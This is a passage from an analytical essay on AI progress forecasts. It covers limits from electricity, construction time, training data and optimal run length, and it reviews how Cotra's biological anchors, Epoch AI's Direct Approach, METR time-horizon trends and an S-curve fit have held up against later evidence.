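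Other limits come from the time it takes to build things. In the US, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, and a new power station waits about five years for a grid connection. Builders can put up a gas or solar plant in under two years once they have the permits. A power line that nobody has started by late 2026 can't help a training run in 2030, but a new gas plant beside the data centre could. Construction time therefore sets a firm ceiling only until the earliest date new work could be finished. After that, the ceiling depends on decisions that companies and governments haven't made yet.

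Electricity prices are a weak limit because power costs much less than chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for new gas plants as well as chips would raise developers' hardware costs by about 20%. It expected the increase to reach 40% by 2030, because chips' computing power per dollar is growing faster than their computing power per watt, so each dollar spent on chips will need more electricity. A developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, so the harder problem is getting it in time.

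### When text runs out

Data needs separate treatment because people have already written most of the text that developers will use this decade. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training datasets with the growth of the stock of human text. They projected dataset sizes in two ways, by extending the historical trend and by working out the best dataset size for the compute they expected developers to have. They estimated the stock from sources such as the number of internet users, the size of web archives and the number of digitised books. Text runs out when the two curves meet:

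years = ln(stock / largest dataset) / (log growth of datasets − log growth of stock)

In 2024 they published a new version with a much later date:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-quality text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Central date | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | mid-2023 to late 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The 2022 range is for the projection from the historical trend. The new central date was more than two years after the end of that range.

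Epoch AI attributes the change in the estimate to two findings. The first is that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. The second is that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues had listed better filtering as something that might prove them wrong, but their range did not account for it.

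For the 2024 version, datasets were growing about 2.4x a year and the largest known one had about 15 trillion tokens. If the stock grows 5% a year, the formula implies that the central estimate of the stock would last 3.6 years, until early 2028. The 90% range runs from 100 trillion tokens, which would last 2.3 years, to 1,000 trillion, which would last 5.1 years. Private messages and closed social media could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half compared with using the public web alone.

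Large errors in the stock therefore cause fairly small errors in the date, as long as datasets keep growing quickly. If they grew only 1.5x a year, 300 trillion tokens would last more than eight years. The date is best read as the latest time by which growth in the use of new text must slow, though it might slow earlier for other reasons.

Developers can also use text faster than this. They often train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B was "overtrained" by a factor of 10. According to Epoch AI, overtraining by a factor of 5 would move the date to 2027, and a factor of 100 would move it to 2025.

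### Ways around the text limit

Larger training runs would remain useful for a while after text ran short, because developers could keep enlarging their models while reusing the same data. Epoch AI estimates that this could give the same benefit as up to 100 times more compute in a run with enough data, after which the gains level off. Images and video might triple the training data, which would allow runs about ten times larger, but it is unclear how much the added data would improve a model's reasoning.

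AI systems can also write training data. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 37 trillion a year, more than twice the largest known training dataset at the time. Most of that output would be poor training material, so developers need a way to select the best. This is easiest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer with less computation than it needs to produce one.

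Making up for a shortage of text with synthetic data therefore requires more compute. In one speculative calculation, Epoch AI estimated that generating good data for a new model could take about as much compute as training it, which would double the total. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network. Models trained mostly on their own output may also stop improving or get worse.

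Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, learned from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. From these it generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Developers can increase this kind of training by having the model make more attempts, but it still needs problems hard enough to learn from.

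*AI in 2030* estimated that developers could plausibly use up public text before 2027. It is hard to tell whether they have, because the leading companies rarely disclose their training data. AI capabilities have improved faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a lack of text has not stopped progress. But text may still have become scarce for ordinary pre-training, which would give developers a reason to turn to reinforcement learning. A forecaster can defend an upper bound on the amount of new human text in a dataset, but that bound doesn't imply a ceiling on training compute.

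### The longest useful training run

Progress elsewhere in the field also limits how long a training run is worth continuing. If a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first with a better model. *AI in 2030* credits this argument to Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022).

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and has to use the chips, algorithms and budget available when the run starts. A run of L years must begin L years before the deadline. If these three inputs together improve at a log rate of g a year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

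L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the benefit of a longer run and the second is the cost of starting earlier. The product is largest when L = 1/g, so the best length is one year divided by the sum of the three log rates:

| Chip performance per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 10x a year | 2.5x a year | 3.4 months |
| 1.3x | 3x | 2.5x | 5.3 months |
| 1.3x | 3x | No growth | 8.8 months |
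| 1.3x | 1.5x | No growth | 18 months |
| 1.3x | No progress | No growth | 3.8 years |

The nine-month maximum that Epoch AI has used elsewhere is close to the third row. Algorithmic progress is the least certain rate, and it has a large effect on the best length. Ho's 80% range of 2x to 50x a year would put the best length between about 13 months and 3 months, respectively, even with constant spending.

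Developers can also exceed the best length with modest losses. A run twice as long as the formula recommends loses about 26% of its potential effective compute, and one three times as long loses 59%. The loss is smaller if the developer can add chips or improve its methods during the run.

Evidence on run lengths is mixed. *AI in 2030* mentions reports of about two months, while Epoch AI and EPRI report that many runs last more than 100 days and expect further growth of 10% to 20% a year. The difference matters for the other limits. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a 5 GW campus could complete a 2×10^29 FLOP training run in 2030 if the run lasted over 300 days, or about 7×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. In two months it would complete about 4×10^28 FLOP.

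The limit on training run length loosens when progress slows. If algorithmic progress fell from 3x to 1.5x a year and spending stopped growing, the best run length would rise from 5.3 months to 18, and the same chips could deliver 3.4 times as much compute in a single run. Under the old trend of 5x growth a year, training compute would take about nine months to grow that much. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown but keeps the maximum run length fixed will therefore set the ceiling on training compute too low.

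## How bounded forecasts of AI progress have fared

A few forecasts that relied on such bounds are now old enough to check. The most detailed, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that much. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide probability distribution but used single best guesses for the growth rates.

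### The structure of Cotra's forecast

Cotra derived the requirement from six comparisons with biology. For the neural-network comparisons, she assumed a model that performs about 10^16 operations a second, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and has about 3×10^14 parameters. Training compute then equals the operations per second times the seconds of experience in each training example times the number of examples.

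Her biggest uncertainty was how many seconds each training example would take. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a long project might work for months before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

| Comparison | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
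| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | – | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback in hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback in months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution used | – | 10% |

According to the forum post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years, up to a limit. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP.

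These assumptions predicted physical compute well. Cotra's cost figures imply that a dollar bought about 1.2×10^17 FLOP in 2020. If the price then halved twice by 2025, $1 billion would buy about 5×10^26 FLOP, which matches the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

### One wrong growth rate

Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander relays a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Crox used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Alexander applies most of the results to both forecasts.

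By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Their figures for spending and prices were close, though they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3x a year and Epoch AI estimates at 3.0x.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or 27.6 in natural logs. Dividing by the log growth rate gives the wait:

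| Growth of effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| 3.6x a year, as assumed | 22 |
| 4.7x, if algorithms improve 1.7x a year | 18 |
| 8.3x, if algorithms improve 3.0x a year | 13 |
| 10.7x, as measured | 12 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes almost nine of the ten years of error. A tenfold error in the requirement would move the date by only 1.8 years at 3.6x growth.

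The 3.6x may be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year, which would lengthen the wait to 30 years. The measured rate is also uncertain. If algorithms improved only 1.5x a year, the low end of one interval for the 3x estimate, the wait would be 16 years, still well short of 22.

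Cotra had warned readers about this part of the forecast, writing in a passage Alexander quotes that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies progress of 1.7x a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI.

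Cotra knew that her source left something out, but she adjusted for it in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains, so progress on it understated progress at the frontier.

Crox's update of Davidson's model moved its date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to 2030. Updating only the growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement after estimating how much research work AI could already do.

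Anybody who used Cotra's forecast to dismiss early dates was in effect treating 1.3x as a maximum, though she didn't present it as one. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median forecast in 2026. Latest dates taken from the same model became more likely to hold.

### Uncertain rates instead of single values

Alexander also quotes a broader criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it treated key variables as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did.

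*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes a similar point about single values but draws the opposite conclusion about dates. Its author gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, so he expected a corrected forecast to be later as well as wider. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, and that possibility turned out to matter more.

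Cotra would have needed a very wide distribution to include growth in effective compute of 10.7x a year. If she had centred it on 3.6x, with equal uncertainty in logs on either side, and 10.7x had been the top of her 90% range, the bottom would have been about 1.2x. The wait would then have been anywhere from 12 to 144 years. That range gives a usable earliest date but barely constrains the latest one.

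### Whether anything caps the compute required

The evolution anchor is the closest thing in Cotra's report to a bound on required compute. She reasoned that natural selection produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, so researchers who used as much should be able to match it. To estimate that amount, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed 10^4 operations a second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

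Cotra gave two reasons to think this much computation is more than enough. Developers had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection was also wasteful, since populations were larger than the search needed and survival is a noisy signal of ability.

She still left a 10% chance that the true requirement is higher, and thought 25% would be defensible. The estimate counts only nervous systems, and she acknowledged that simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation. It also assumes that developers already have suitable training environments. Evolution had the whole natural world as its training environment, and simulating even part of it could add a great deal of computation.

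In a 2023 mentorship project, Ahuja and Schmidt revisited the anchor and lowered its upper bound fivefold, to 2×10^40 FLOP. They also criticised the method because some of its inputs vary by many orders of magnitude and it is unclear how computation translates into intelligence. The fivefold reduction is small compared with these uncertainties.

Even a correct cap on physical compute would not settle the date, which also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose physical compute stops growing at 1.6×10^31 FLOP, the most a run could reach in 2030 using all the electricity generated in the United States. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about six billion. Starting from the algorithms of 2020, that would take about 20 years if they improve 3x a year and about 86 years at 1.3x.

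The lifetime anchor, the smallest, has already been tested. If algorithms improved 3x a year from 2020 to 2025, training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 100 times the anchor's median. Cotra expected transformative AI to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, which hasn't happened. So a human lifetime's worth of learning, even multiplied by 1,000 to allow for less efficient methods, was probably too low an estimate.

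### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives an upper bound from language models instead of biology. It estimates how much training a model needs before a judge can't tell its scientific writing from an expert's. A scaling law predicts the size of the model's errors. The smaller the errors, the more text a judge has to read to spot the difference.

The calculation depends on two judgements. The first is how much text the model must produce without being caught. Epoch AI used an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper. The second is how much more text a person needs than an ideal statistical judge to catch the model. Epoch AI's median guess was 53 times as much, and it called this perhaps the most subjective input. At the middle of the range for text length, the model would therefore have to fool an ideal judge for only about 400 tokens.

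The result is only a soft upper bound, so Epoch AI got a central estimate by shifting the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. The shift reduces each requirement's distance from that point to five-sevenths of its original value on a log scale, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35.

This adjustment is also based on judgement. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep learning remained the dominant method. For a requirement of 10^32 FLOP, the adjustment brings the date forward by about two years if effective compute grows 10.7x a year, and by about 3.6 years if it grows 3.6x a year.

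With that correction, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with 10% of outcomes by 2025 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI described these dates as the output of a simple extrapolation, not its overall view. In each simulated future, the model draws one growth rate for spending and another for algorithms, and holds each constant until the trend nears a limit. This addresses only half of Hobbhahn's criticism, because the rates are uncertain but can't drift or change suddenly before then.

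Epoch AI's range for spending growth shows how much can depend on the choice of sample. The first 80% range, based on the very largest training runs, was 1.3x to 1.9x a year. In October 2023, Epoch AI switched to all significant runs in its data, and the range became 2.5x to 3.5x. Its later estimate for the largest runs, 3.5x a year, is far above the first range and at the top of the second.

### Yudkowsky's objection

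Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can estimate the requirement. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a set of imagined conversations that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and projected when supercomputers would match it. Computers reached that speed by 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow.

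In Yudkowsky's account, when AI arrives depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast knowledge of AI grows, and how much computing power it takes to build AI with a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how it changes the amount of computing power needed. Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, they would therefore know little about when AI will arrive.

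He is confident that the requirement could fall below what the brain uses. Computers can perform billions of sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform perhaps a few hundred. He also estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature.

This argument weakens a central estimate more than an upper bound. If better knowledge can only lower the requirement, then 10^41 FLOP remains enough, and AI may arrive sooner. The upper bound could be wrong only if researchers lack some insight that no amount of compute can replace. Moravec's estimate of how much compute would be enough was wrong, which shows that this kind of failure can happen. But he compared computer speed with brain speed and didn't estimate the compute needed for training. Cotra's method includes training compute, so his failure isn't direct evidence against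 her method.

Karnofsky's reply, that something close to current methods might well succeed, has held up fairly well. Alexander points out that by 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and the scaling laws had mostly held. He adds that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

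Reasoning models fall between the two positions. They kept the basic technology but got much more out of a given amount of training compute, a mild version of the change in knowledge that Yudkowsky described. Alexander thinks the change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

### A forecast that ties capability to compute

Later forecasts predict measured capabilities, so forecasters can check them sooner than forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The most common measure is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each system's results, showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

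*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, links this measure to compute in two steps. First, a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + algorithmic progress)

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, and all growth rates are logarithmic. Second, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers spend on experiments:

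algorithmic progress = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate, and the equations combine to

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, as long as γ, λ and β stay constant.

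To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how well balanced each model's size and data were. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the authors don't consider the evidence decisive.

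The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays later milestones more because a larger part of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 on the old trend arrives in 2032, and one due in 2035 arrives in 2042. Systems reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks later than they reach 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

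The model assumes that compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits research. It therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. In an appendix, the authors add researchers to the model and find the same result if labour and compute slow together. If AI systems supplied more research labour while compute slowed, the delays would be shorter.

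The delay could be shorter than seven years if software progress is faster, or longer if spending is cut more deeply than OpenAI projected, so seven years is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

### A trend that sped up

The forecast also assumes that METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about 207 days, or 3.4x growth per year. In January 2026, it estimated 196 days for the whole series but only 89 days, or 17x growth per year, for the period since 2024. METR later corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 89-day estimate by only a few days.

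The original fit gave little reason to expect a doubling time of 89 days. METR reported that a constant growth rate explained 98% of the variation. With about 15 models, the usual regression formula then gives a 95% interval of roughly 190 to 226 days for the doubling time. Allowing for the choice of tasks would widen the interval, but its lower end would have to fall below half the central estimate to include 89 days.

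The error in the predicted time horizon grew quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from there, the best model would have reached about 3.6 hours by March 2026. That month, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more.

METR can't say how much more, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result still shows that a ceiling of a few hours was too low. But until METR has longer tasks, its measurements can't show whether growth has continued at the recent pace, so a lower bound on later growth can't be tested.

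The speed-up also weakens the proportional link between time horizon and compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models had grown at nearly the same log rate. Since 2024, METR's measure of time horizon has grown at a log rate of 2.8 a year, while OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, a log rate of 1.4. This rough comparison suggests that the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth has doubled. If so, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 178, which is still shorter than the seven-month doubling time that the forecast started from.

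Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, using data up to a cutoff date, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It repeated this with successively later cutoffs. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Progress had sped up on METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

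The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly. Capabilities in general may have a lower maximum growth rate than these measures suggest, but a forecaster would need other benchmarks to show it.

### The S-curve hypothesis

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models up to November 2025. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. The fit puts the inflection at 6 June 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun.

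The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon but the errors are measured in the time horizon itself. On that scale, a 20% miss on a two-hour time horizon counts far more than a 20% miss on a two-minute one, so the result depends mainly on a few models from 2025. The fit also uses all the data, leaving none to test its predictions.

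An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date in Ge and colleagues' forecast, so the forecast ceiling should be less than about twice GPT-5's time horizon. That time horizon was 214 minutes on METR's revised scale, which puts the ceiling below about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded it in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues dated their preprint, with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

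They also proposed a more complex model, in which capability is the product of a base model and its reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several S-curves that start at different times can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. Steady growth would then depend on a supply of new breakthroughs. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

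Nobody can test the second date with METR's current tasks. Other evidence shows no plateau so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising about 14 points a year, and METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress after October 2025 than before. A slowdown in reasoning could still appear later.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility. METR's exponential and Ge and colleagues' S-curve both fitted past data closely, but both were too low within months.

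### Which bounds failed

Most of these authors offered best guesses or illustrations, not strict limits. The table shows how their figures fare when treated as bounds.

| Figure used as a bound | Kind | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at most 1.3x a year | Rate | Failed, at about 3x or more |
| Spending on training grows at most 1.9x a year | Rate | Failed, at about 3.5x |
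| Time horizons double no faster than every 207 days | Rate | Failed, at 89 days since 2024 |
| Time horizons level off below about seven hours | Level | Failed, at 16 hours or more |
| 10^41 FLOP is enough for transformative AI | Requirement | Not testable yet |
| Transformative AI arrives by 2060 | Date | Open |
| Month-long tasks at 50% reliability wait until 2033 | Date | Open |

All four failures were upper bounds that proved too low, but they had different causes. Cotra misjudged how a narrow benchmark related to the frontier, and Epoch AI's first spending range came from an unrepresentative sample. The two time-horizon bounds failed because reasoning models changed the trend, so they count as a single surprise.

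The requirement bound may stay untested for decades. It would fail only if a developer used the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP and still fell short, and success with less compute would confirm the bound without showing how loose it was. The compute-slowdown forecast will be tested much sooner. If AI systems complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029, they will have kept pace with the old trend and reached that level four years earlier than the slowdown forecast predicted.
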